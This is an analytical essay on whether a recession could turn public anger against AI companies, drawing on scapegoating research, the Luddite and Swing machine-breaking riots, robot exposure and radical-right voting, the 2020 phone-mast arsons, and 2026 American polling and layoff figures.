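The Covid-19 pandemic was both an economic shock and a health emergency. It shows more clearly than most recessions how people choose a culprit, because many Americans linked the virus to China, and President Trump called it the "China Virus".

*Scapegoating and Discrimination in Times of Crisis*, by Luca, Pronkina and Rossi, examines bookings on Airbnb, the home-rental website. At the start of the pandemic, American hosts with distinctively Asian names lost 20 per cent of their guests relative to hosts with distinctively white names. Hosts with Black or Hispanic names had no similar loss. If hardship simply made people more hostile to minorities, all three groups should have lost guests. Some guests may have feared infection more than they wanted to punish anyone, but a host's surname is no guide to whether the host is ill.

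A crisis can also encourage hostility to people with no connection to it. In experiments reported in *Crises and Scapegoating*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2022) found that Americans were much more willing to publicly support a permanent ban on immigration from Mexico when they could say they were worried about the spread of Covid-19. A permanent ban would be a strange response to a temporary outbreak, and the economists conclude that the crisis gave people a respectable reason to express an extreme view.

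The surveys of prejudice may partly measure this. A recession could give people a similar excuse, so that someone who has long disliked immigrants now complains about competition for jobs. People linked to AI could be targeted in the same way. Someone who resents the wealth of technology executives might find it easier to demand harsh treatment for them once unemployment is high, whether or not AI caused it. But in both cases the target would be a group that many people already disliked, and immigrants have been disliked for much longer than AI engineers.

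### Why votes change more than violence

Studies find weaker effects on violence than on attitudes and voting partly because they have fewer hate crimes to count. Surveys and elections record the views of thousands or millions of people, whereas the average American county has a reported hate crime about once every five months. If a recession raised that rate by a tenth, a county would see one extra crime about every four years, and a change in how the police keep records could easily hide it. The weak results therefore don't rule out an effect on violence, but they make a very large one unlikely.

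Resentful people can also vote in a few minutes at no risk, while an attacker has to find a victim and may go to prison. Green and colleagues add that anger fades quickly. In a 1948 experiment, rats that had received an electric shock attacked another rat placed with them two seconds later, but not one placed with them after six seconds. People can stay angry for much longer than rats, but group attacks take planning, and a person who has lost a job may have calmed down by the time anyone organises one. This could explain why child abuse seems to increase in downturns when hate crime doesn't, since the child is already in the house when the adult gets angry.

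Politicians can keep anger going by telling people whom to blame. The second part of Hovland and Sears's article linked the state of the economy to votes for the party in power, and later research in many countries has confirmed that link. Green and colleagues think the economy was related differently to voting and lynching because of what leaders talked about. Candidates constantly tell voters that the government is to blame for a bad economy. Southern officials who defended lynching usually accused Black people of immorality, not of causing low cotton prices.

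Their historical examples fit this pattern. Before the 1917 riots in St. Louis, propaganda portrayed Black labourers as a threat to white workers' jobs, and in the 1970s the Ku Klux Klan recruited in economically depressed areas. These examples suggest that political entrepreneurs can turn hardship into violence, but they don't test the idea, because nobody has counted the places where leaders blamed a minority and no violence followed.

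The election results cast doubt on the claim that people would turn on the AI industry. After financial crises, far-right parties, which often blame minorities and foreigners, gained votes. Far-left parties, which are more likely to blame the rich, did not gain on average. This pattern could change if right-wing politicians also campaigned against AI companies, or if AI had visibly caused the crisis.

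It also matters whether the politician is in power. In *When blame avoidance backfires*, Porumbescu, Moynihan and colleagues told Americans about the poor state of Covid-19 testing and tested whether blaming an outside group would protect political leaders. Instead, people blamed the leaders more, and the increase was greatest among conservatives. A government that blamed AI companies for a recession might likewise remind voters that it had failed to regulate them, while an opposition party could make the same accusation without having to defend its own record.

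## When workers attacked machines, and when they blamed someone else

Machine-breaking is a closer precedent for anger over AI than attacks on minorities are, because machine-breakers believed, often correctly, that the machines were taking their work. English workers smashed machines on a large scale twice in the early nineteenth century. When robots spread through factories almost two hundred years later, hardly anyone attacked them, and many of the workers most at risk voted for parties that campaigned against immigration.

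### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816. They signed their threatening letters as Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire, where knitters smashed the stocking frames of employers who cut their pay or turned out shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked frames that did the job with far fewer people. Crowds in Lancashire attacked mills that used power looms.

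The Luddites had few lawful ways to complain. Most could not vote, and Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to band together for higher wages. The croppers had relied on an old law against one of the machines, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. In 1812 the knitters got a bill to regulate their trade through the House of Commons, but the House of Lords rejected it. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death the same year. That April, near Huddersfield, Luddites shot dead a mill owner named William Horsfall, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

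Historians disagree about how much machines mattered in these protests. Stocking frames were more than two hundred years old by 1811, so the knitters can't have been objecting to a new invention. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues think that accounts of the Luddites, and of the Swing riots of 1830, have "greatly exaggerated" workers' fear of replacement. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth quote this view in their 2018 policy brief *Rage against the machines* and ask why the rioters of 1830 attacked machines if machines were not the problem.

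### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husks. English farm labourers did it by hand with a flail, a stick hinged to a longer handle, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and after 1810 the machines became cheap and reliable enough to spread. A worker with a horse-driven machine could thresh about five times as much as one with a flail, and a worker with a water-driven machine could thresh about ten times as much.

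On 28 August 1830, a crowd of 400 labourers in Kent destroyed their landlord's machine. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties over the next two years, including arson, looting and attacks on the officials who ran poor relief. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Farmers received threatening letters from "Captain Swing", a fictional figure like Ned Ludd. The government sent in the army, and a special court passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities did not carry out.

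Nobody kept a list of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, built one from advertisements for farms for sale or lease, which usually described the farm's equipment. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers and found 549 advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, in 466 parishes. They added the machines named in official surveys of farming, then compared the list with court and newspaper records of riots in 9,674 parishes.

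Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with at least one. The presence of a machine was therefore associated with almost double the risk, though about three-quarters of the parishes that had one saw no riot.

The comparison could understate the machines' effect if farmers who expected trouble avoided them, or overstate it if something else about a parish attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth addressed this by comparing parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines only paid for themselves on wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because the country's heavy clay held too much water. Parishes with only clay soil had about half as many machines and half as many riots as parishes with no clay. Clay had made no clear difference to unrest in the decades before 1830.

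By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure is far above the average of 0.3 riots per parish, but the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of these, or about one in nine. If each recorded machine stands for nine real ones, 6.5 riots per recorded machine is about 0.7 per real machine. The method assumes that clay affected riots only through the machines. That may not be quite true, because the spring and summer of 1830 were unusually wet and could have hurt farms on clay differently from farms on lighter land.

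Threshing machines had been spreading for two decades before the riots, but the countryside did not rise until a poor harvest coincided with news of revolutions in France and Belgium. This fits the argument about AI and recessions, that people put up with a technology for years and turn on it when times get worse. The evidence is thin, however. Records of earlier unrest are patchy, and the study covers only one great wave of riots, so it cannot show whether the machines would have provoked riots in a run of good years.

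### Other work, common land and poor relief

Labourers were less likely to riot over a machine if they could earn a living another way. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes into a nearer and a farther half by distance to the closest of 15 manufacturing centres. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half, where a labourer who lost his winter threshing could walk to a town and look for factory work.

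By contrast, the link between machines and riots was much stronger where landowners had enclosed more land. Over the previous decades, enclosure had turned land that villagers used in common into private fields, so labourers who had kept a cow or a few sheep there lost that income. Caprettini and Voth also found some evidence that machines were less strongly linked to riots in parishes with more generous poor relief, an early form of welfare payment.

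These comparisons are weaker than the main result because the soil method no longer works with half the data. They rest instead on simple correlations, which the economists describe as suggestive. Still, they offer a plausible reason why a recession might make AI more dangerous politically. In a boom, an illustrator who loses clients to an image generator can find other work, much as a labourer near Manchester could. In a slump that other work disappears, even if AI has not taken any more jobs.

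### Did breaking the machines work?

In many villages, the labourers first asked farmers to destroy the machines themselves, and broke them when the farmers refused. This was fairly sensible, because the farmer still had a barn full of wheat and, without the machine, would need men with flails to thresh it that winter.

The riots also seem to have discouraged farmers from adopting new machines. Caprettini and Voth's 2018 brief reported that farmers in places with unrest later avoided new machines of all kinds, and that patenting was higher the farther a parish was from the violence, a pattern that had not existed before 1830. The working paper version, *Rage Against the Machines*, described a slowdown that lasted for decades. This finding deserves less weight than the link between machines and riots, because the brief gives no figures for the slowdown and the 2020 article leaves the finding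 out.

Attacks on AI would help the attackers much less. If someone burned down a data centre, the company would run its software from another one, and a laid-off copywriter would still be out of work. At most, an attack could frighten companies into using less AI, and she would have to wait a long time to benefit.

### Could people hurt by AI organise?

Wyler reports that Voth doubts a repeat of 1830 mainly because the people AI threatens are too scattered to organise. Another reason, from Voth's 2020 article with Caprettini, is that threshing was the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most English counties, and it disappeared quickly. Later technologies displaced smaller groups, such as telephone operators, more gradually.

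But the people most exposed to AI are concentrated in certain places. Brookings, a Washington think tank, ranked American counties by their exposure, and the highly exposed places include Manhattan, San Francisco, the heart of Silicon Valley and the Seattle area. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024. In those 62, between 14 and 19 per cent of workers were in occupations where AI could do the tasks and people were already using it more to automate work than to assist with it. That is a large share, though much smaller than the share of labourers in a wheat-growing parish. These cities also have many other employers, and in 1830 the presence of other employers helped to keep the peace.

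The other reply to Voth is that people no longer need to live near one another to organise. In 1830 unrest spread outwards from the first riot, and parishes closer to it had more incidents. News of a protest now reaches everyone at once, and a graphic designer and a paralegal can join the same online group without meeting. They might also find a common target in data centres. In a poll reported by The New Republic, 60 per cent of voters wanted a pause on building them.

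However, people who agree in a poll will not necessarily gather to act on their views. The Kent labourers knew one another, worked for the same farmers and could see who turned up. People who oppose a data centre may share a town, but many are worried about electricity bills rather than losing their jobs. Social media can help strangers run petitions and campaigns, but it is less useful for gathering a crowd.

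### Robots and the radical right

Industrial robots spread through European factories from the 1990s, but the workers they threatened did not form a new Luddite movement. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig of Bocconi University used surveys from 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 to study how such workers voted.

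Researchers usually judge someone's exposure to automation by their current job, which misses the people automation has hurt most. A man who lost his job on a car assembly line and now drives a taxi would look safe from robots. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots arrived, based on their age, sex, education and region. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots.

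According to Bocconi University, a person more exposed than three-quarters of the sample was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than a person less exposed than three-quarters of it. Average support for these parties was only about 5 per cent, so this is a large difference. In the Nord region of France in 2002, where exposure varied widely between people, the gap between the most and least exposed reached 6.5 points.

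A vote for the radical right doesn't prove that the voter blames immigrants for the effects of robots. The link between exposure to robots and radical-right voting held even after the researchers allowed for people's views on immigration, so part of it may be a protest against whoever was in office. People more exposed to robots were also less satisfied with the government and with democracy. *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier working paper by the same researchers, found that these people also felt less able to influence politics.

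More direct evidence of misplaced blame comes from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. In 2016, workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to want less immigration and fewer trade agreements. The pattern also held among workers such as teachers and restaurant staff, whose jobs cannot move abroad and face hardly any competition from imports. Only three of 3,650 people mentioned automation or technology when asked to name the most important problem facing the country.

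People who blame immigration or trade for job losses caused by automation may not simply be mistaken. In three studies described in Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people evidence that automation threatened jobs far more than immigration or trade did, but their views on immigration and trade stayed the same. Zhang concluded that economic anxiety may matter less to these voters than a feeling that outsiders threaten them. Another possibility is that people knew what robots were doing but thought a government could stop only immigration.

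### Losing status

People can also lose social status without losing much income, and an influential theory holds that this drives support for the radical right. Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, used a survey question that asks people to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder representing society. Among people with the same income, education and type of job in 15 democracies in 2009, moving from the upper-middle to the lower-middle part of the ladder raised the predicted chance of voting for a right-wing populist party from about 6 per cent to about 11 per cent.

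Gidron and Hall also found that in ten of the twelve countries with enough data, men aged 30 to 65 without a college education placed themselves lower in society, relative to everyone else, than similar men had 25 to 30 years earlier. In nine of the twelve, women had risen relative to men. The researchers suggest that the loss of secure factory jobs and a change in what society admires both contributed. They didn't follow the same individuals over time, so they cannot show that losing status made anyone change their vote.

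In Gidron and Hall's data, people near the bottom of the social ladder were no less likely to vote for the populist right than people just above them. This fits awkwardly with their theory, which predicted the strongest support a few rungs above the bottom, among people who still have some status to lose. Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation, also describes the far right's core supporters as people in that position.

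AI could threaten the status of lawyers, accountants and others who have never had to worry about losing it. The political economist Julian Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India with support from his employer, the AI company Google DeepMind. He reports in *What is Work For?* (2026) that about a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the money. The rest cared most about the work itself, the company of colleagues or the respect their job earned them, and these attitudes were about equally common among rich and poor.

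Workers motivated by money had the bleakest view of AI's political effects to begin with. But expecting AI to damage jobs in their industry was linked to a sharper increase in political pessimism, and in the feeling that the system is "rigged", among workers who valued their work for other reasons. Benefits alone might therefore do little to calm them. Jacobs found that one worker in five would refuse to quit even for a guaranteed income 20 per cent above their current pay. The survey was done only once, though, and people who are gloomy about politics may simply be gloomy about AI as well.

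### When do people blame the technology?

The labourers of 1830 could see the machine in the barn, and they knew the farmer who had bought it and the men it had replaced. Jobs lost to robots are usually harder to see, because the factory stops replacing workers who retire and young men who would once have got jobs there never apply. Bocconi University reports Colantone's point that firms with robots tend to be successful, whereas competition from imports has shut down whole industrial districts. A busy factory full of robots therefore looks like good news for the town and gives people less reason to be angry than a closed one.

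AI resembles both cases in some ways. Software that takes over a few tasks at a time is even harder to notice than a robot, but companies that name AI as the reason for job cuts give people a clear target for their anger. Farm labourers did not own threshing machines, whereas people use AI themselves, at home and at work, and may be reluctant to condemn something they find useful.

Stanig told PsyPost he suspects that the reaction to robots went to the right partly because trade unions had declined. A union can turn a complaint about a machine into a demand for retraining, shorter hours or a share of the profits. Workers without a union have to rely on whatever explanation politicians give them.

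The politicians most likely to win these voters are not currently blaming AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used an AI model to sort more than 1.5 million speeches made in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and April 2026, and checked a sample by hand. They found 5,317 speeches about AI and work. Where speakers took a clear view of AI's effect on workers, radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity in at least 80 per cent of speeches and as a threat in about a third (a speech could do both). Radical-left parties presented it as a threat in about 90 per cent.

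This could change quickly. Fewer than one in a hundred speeches were about AI and work in 2026, still too few for many parties to have a long record that would make switching sides embarrassing. Chueri and Törnberg also found that opposition parties were more likely than governing parties to describe AI as a threat. A radical-right party in opposition during a recession would have an obvious reason to do so, especially if voters had already begun to blame AI companies.

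Studies of workers exposed to AI have reached opposite conclusions. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers western Europe, found that people in exposed occupations leaned towards the mainstream right and away from the left and the populist right. Many of them expected AI to raise their pay. But *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* found more support for the radical right among exposed workers in 26 European countries. The difference may be partly because the second study's surveys date mostly from before ChatGPT, and because it measured exposure by comparing the tasks in each job with the abilities described in patents.

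It is also unclear whether exposed workers will stay optimistic. In experiments in the United States and Britain, people who were told that AI replaces jobs had less trust in democratic institutions, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. Like the workers threatened by robots, they directed their worry about a technology at the political system.

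### The phone masts of 2020

In April 2020, people in Britain began setting fire to mobile phone masts. A theory had spread online that 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, caused Covid-19 or helped it spread. But the outbreak was also growing fast in Iran, which had no public 5G network at the time. Arsonists damaged dozens of masts. Many carried no 5G equipment, and one served an emergency hospital for Covid patients in Birmingham. Strangers abused and threatened telephone engineers in the street, including some who were laying ordinary broadband cable.

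This was scapegoating in the full sense, because the masts had nothing to do with the disease. Some campaigners had worried about radiation from mobile phones since the 1990s, and during the pandemic that fear became an explanation for the disease. Glick's model of scapegoating fits this fairly well, because believers thought the phone companies had the power to cause the harm, and the masts were a nearby target for punishment. Many people blamed China in the same weeks, so a crisis can have more than one scapegoat.

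The arsonists lacked the shared ties that Voth thinks a riot requires, but they chose the same kind of target within a few weeks. The fires became less frequent within months and did not stop the companies from building 5G networks.

The phone mast fires are weaker evidence about the effects of hard times. Britain had been in lockdown for only about two weeks when they began, and the government had promised to pay most of the wages of people who could not work. Fear of the disease, and the boredom and isolation of lockdown, are more likely causes than lost income. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because scientists could say with confidence that phone masts do not spread a virus. In a recession, AI might be responsible for some of the lost jobs, so a claim that it had caused the whole recession would be much harder to refute.

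## What the public fears about AI, and whether hardship drives it

The argument's third premise is that unease about AI is widespread and that much of it concerns people's livelihoods. American polls from 2026 support both claims. But a downturn would increase the unease only if people turned against AI as their own finances got worse, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### How widespread the unease is

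Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a Washington polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives yearly figures showing that nearly all the growth in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were more concerned rose from 38 to 52 per cent. That share was 37 per cent in 2021 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since 2023.

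The wording of a question changes the numbers, but negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys that Roser (2026) compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. The comparison included only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be badly wrong. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37 per cent of people chose. Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 55 per cent expected more harm, while 34 per cent expected more good.

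Many of these people are only mildly worried. In an Ipsos survey in October 2026, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society, and 2 per cent called it "extremely good". The 17 per cent figure is probably a better guide than Pew's 52 per cent to how many people might join a backlash.

Most Americans seem to want restraint on AI. In NBC's March poll, 57 per cent of registered voters said its risks outweigh its benefits (Smith, *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*, 2026). In October, 64 per cent of Americans told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). But the people CBS News polled in September wanted to slow AI down, not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*).

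### What people are afraid of

Job loss is among the most common fears. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to leave the United States with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs. Far fewer people fear for their own work. In a Gallup survey, 27 per cent of workers said technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). The two questions differ, but many people evidently expect AI to take other people's jobs.

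People can also expect AI to take jobs while the economy grows. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of more than 7,300 adults in which people expected AI to speed up growth but not to create work. Someone who believes this might resent AI companies even during a boom.

Other fears have less to do with work:

- **Loss of control.** In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival. Some 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The question asked only whether AI "could potentially" do this, so a concerned person may still think it unlikely. Many people in an international poll covered by GZERO Media (2026) also described AI taking control as a major source of anxiety.
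- **Privacy.** About seven in ten Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026*.
- **Data centres.** Between April and June 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*. Residents complained about electricity bills, water and strain on the grid.
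- **Children.** Families have sued AI companies over several deaths, including those of teenagers. People who grew up with social media also worry about becoming addicted to AI.

Dislike of the very rich is harder to measure. About six in ten Americans lack confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly, but people can distrust a company without minding how rich its owners are. A larger share, 67 per cent, have little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively. People who trust neither may doubt that they can get redress.

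A recession would probably affect these fears differently. Worry about work would likely grow, and a rise in electricity bills would hurt more. There is no obvious reason why fear of losing control of AI would change.

### Income, age and sex

If hardship drives unease about AI, poorer people should be more uneasy. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have on society and on them personally over the next 20 years.

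| Group | Expect harm to society | Expect harm to themselves | Expect benefit to themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 40% | 32% | 17% |
| Middle income | 42% | 32% | 22% |
| Upper income | 33% | 24% | 34% |
| Ages 18–29 | 48% | 37% | 20% |
| Ages 65 and over | 35% | 28% | 17% |
| Men | 36% | 27% | 29% |
| Women | 43% | 33% | 17% |

Lower-income people were no more likely than middle-income people to expect harm from AI. The clearest difference was that better-off people were more hopeful, and theirs was the only income group in which more people expected to gain from AI than to lose.

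The table understates the link with income because 27 per cent of the lower group were unsure how AI would affect them, compared with 11 per cent of the upper group. Among those who gave an opinion, about 44 per cent of the lower group expected harm to themselves, compared with 39 per cent of the middle group and 27 per cent of the upper group. Gallup found a similar pattern in 2023, when 27 per cent of workers earning under $100,000 feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete, against 17 per cent of those earning more, according to America's New Majority Project's *Replaced by a Machine?*.

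The difference between young and old is larger. In the NBC poll, young voters and women under 50 had sharply negative views of AI, while men over 50 were about evenly divided. Income could explain this, since young people and women earn less on average than older men. But it could equally reflect what they use AI for, or how they expect it to affect friendships and creative work. Pew found that adults under 30 largely think AI will make connection and creativity harder to find.

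People over 65 do not fit the economic explanation well. In Pew's June survey they were the age group most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 59 per cent, although most have retired. They were also the least likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

The best evidence for the economic explanation is the change in opinion among young people. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 to 55 per cent, and the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56 to 47 per cent, so the two age groups moved in opposite directions while the national figure held steady. Nolan reports that in a Gallup poll published in April, excitement about AI among Generation Z (roughly, people born after the mid-1990s) had fallen from 36 to 22 per cent in a year and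 anger had risen from 22 to 31 per cent. Gallup attributed the anger to fears that AI is destroying entry-level jobs.

Party loyalty also affects how people see AI. In September, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Since 2024, the share of Democrats who lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has risen by 20 points to 74 per cent, while the Republican share has fallen from 70 to 61 per cent. The White House changed hands in between, so some of the unease about AI may really be about who is in government.

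### Workers whose jobs AI can do

The prospect of hardship might matter more than hardship itself. If so, the most worried people should be those in office jobs that AI can already partly do, even if they are well paid.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, 53 per cent feared that AI would replace a job in their household, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Graduates were both the most likely to use AI and the most worried about their jobs, as da Costa reports in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. In earlier Gallup polls, workers without degrees were much more afraid than graduates in 2021 that technology would replace them, but by 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, graduates were almost as afraid.

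Another poll points the other way. In AM 1460 The Answer's *70% of Americans 'concerned' AI will take jobs*, a pollster says that people with less education were more concerned. About 41 per cent of those in households earning under $50,000 worried that AI would replace them at work. The two polls may have measured different things. A cleaner, for example, might expect AI to destroy many jobs but not their own. Settling the matter would require answers sorted by occupation. Education is a poor substitute, because a nurse and a copywriter may both have degrees.

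Pew's breakdowns also don't include local unemployment, but the timing of the national figures offers a rough test of whether hardship drives concern about AI. American unemployment has been below 5 per cent since September 2021, so concern jumped between 2022 and 2023 when there was no slump and inflation was falling. The spread of ChatGPT is a much better explanation.

### Countries where AI is popular

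People in poorer countries generally worry less about AI than people in richer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if hardship were the main cause. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers 37 countries and reports that concern is especially widespread in the high-income ones. Pew Research Center's previous international survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), also found more concern than excitement overall. In India, 19 per cent of adults were mainly concerned, compared with half of Americans, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*.

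People in rich countries may worry more about AI because those countries have more of the office jobs it threatens. South Korea fits this poorly, since it is rich and has plenty of office workers, yet only 16 per cent of its adults were mainly concerned about AI. Koreans may expect the country's electronics industry to profit from AI, or may trust their institutions more to manage it.

Within countries, however, people with less education were more concerned about AI, as were women and older people, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). But an Indian with a much lower income than a poorly educated American may be enthusiastic about it. How people expect AI to affect their position seems to matter more than how poor they are.

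### Does fear of AI explain gloom about the economy?

Since 2022, Americans have been gloomier about the economy than one would expect from unemployment and inflation, a gap commentators call the "vibecession". Some blame misleading social media posts, some blame high prices, and others think the economy is worse than it looks from the headline figures. In a June blog post, *Is AI Anxiety Causing the Vibecession?*, Werner (2026) tested whether fear of AI was part of the reason.

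Werner used pre-pandemic data on unemployment, inflation and interest rates to predict the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment. The prediction roughly matched the actual index until 2022, when the index fell far below it. The gap opened shortly before ChatGPT came out, but fear of AI might still have kept it open.

The Michigan survey also asks people how likely they are to lose their job in the next five years. In 2025 the average answer was unusually high for a time of low unemployment, and Werner suspected that AI was the reason. He added these answers to the model to see whether they explained why people were less cheerful than it predicted, and concluded that the data did not support his theory.

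This is a modest test. The question is only a rough measure of fear of AI, since people can expect to lose their jobs for many reasons, and national averages cannot show whether the people who fear AI are the same ones who feel gloomy. Werner also asked whether fear of AI makes people gloomy about the economy, whereas the scapegoating argument is that a bad economy makes people more afraid of AI or angrier about it. Still, if fear of AI and economic gloom were closely connected, his figures would probably show some sign of it.

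In the late 1990s, few Americans thought the internet threatened their jobs or their society. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *Why Aren't We Partying Like It's 1999?* that AI, by contrast, is spreading anxiety even as it increases national output. He thinks AI may well eliminate large categories of jobs but doubts it will cause mass unemployment, which people have wrongly predicted from automation since the 1930s.

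### The American economy in late 2026

The United States is not in the sort of downturn the argument describes. Unemployment fell from 4.1 per cent in October to 4 per cent in November. But Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate could fall despite the job losses because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and the labour force shrank by 178,000.

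Economists disagree about how worrying the slowdown in U.S. hiring is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and officials cut 78,000 jobs from their earlier estimates for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers have added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, which is slow by recent standards. But in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that with almost no net immigration, even 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Carl Weinberg, of the consultancy High Frequency Economics, thinks the country is at or near full employment.

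Even so, many people are getting poorer. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year and prices by 3.7 per cent, so an hour's pay buys a little less than it did. This is a milder hardship than losing a job, but it affects far more people.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, up from 43,994 in October, according to a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) reports that employers attributed 28 per cent of the cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions. The firms that named AI included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies. Total cuts for the first 11 months of the year were still 41 per cent lower than in the same months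 of 2025.

*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, reports that US employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, and for 142,393 since January. The 11-month total is less than one in a thousand of the roughly 160 million jobs Americans hold.

The jump also shows that the figures measure announced job cuts, not how many people AI has already replaced. AI accounted for at most about 3 per cent of October's cuts and 28 per cent of November's, but its ability to replace people cannot have grown ninefold in a month. A single announcement by a large company can move the total, and some of the jobs will not disappear for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to cut 20 to 30 per cent of its supply-chain staff by 2030.

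Employers also have reasons to blame AI for job cuts it did not cause. Suppose a retailer opened too many warehouses and must now dismiss 500 people. If the chief executive admits the mistake, investors may lose confidence, but if she says AI has made the company more efficient, its share price may rise. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (October 2026) says the labour data do not support employers' explanations. Nolan thinks the public has accepted the story after years of hearing executives blame AI.

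Announcements can also understate AI's effect. If a law firm stops hiring junior staff because software now drafts its contracts, nobody loses a job and the firm announces nothing. Graduates would feel this first, and it would look much like an ordinary hiring slowdown, which also hurts job seekers more than people with jobs.

To separate the effects of AI and weak demand, a researcher could compare junior hiring for work AI can do and work it can't, ideally within the same companies. If both fell equally, weak demand would be the likelier cause. According to CFi.CN, research so far has found no mass unemployment from AI, though large companies that adopt it make relatively more cuts and people early in their careers suffer more. This doesn't prove that AI caused the cuts, because a company under pressure to save money may be more likely both to buy AI and to dismiss staff.

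### How much of the unease is economic?

A large part of the unease is about the economy, since most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs. Much less of it seems to come from people's own hardship. If everyone had answered Pew's February survey as the upper-income group did, 33 per cent would have expected AI to harm society, instead of 40 per cent, so income differences account for about a sixth of the negative answers. The share expecting AI to harm them personally would have been 24 per cent instead of 31, or about a quarter less.

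These figures are rough and could be wrong in either direction. Better-off people are also more likely to use chatbots (66 per cent do, compared with 41 per cent of the lower group), so familiarity may explain some of the gap. On the other hand, Pew sorted people by their 2024 earnings, so someone who earned a good salary that year and lost the job in 2025 still counts as well off. We can therefore learn little from the figures about sudden losses of income, which the argument is about.

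Pew could test this directly, because it surveys a standing panel and can question the same people again. It could compare how views of AI changed among people who lost a job with how they changed among similar people in work over the same period. But it would need a much larger sample. If one in 50 of the 3,488 people in the June survey had lost a job during the year, there would be about 70 of them, and the margin of error for a group that small is about 12 percentage points. The survey could miss an effect as large as the whole gap between the upper and lower income groups.

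Towns that lost a large employer for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a cancelled defence contract, would provide a stronger test. If people there turned against AI more than people in similar towns, hardship would be the likely cause. If views changed only where the employer had blamed AI for the closure, the explanation people heard would matter more than their lost income.

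## Threats and violence against people linked to AI

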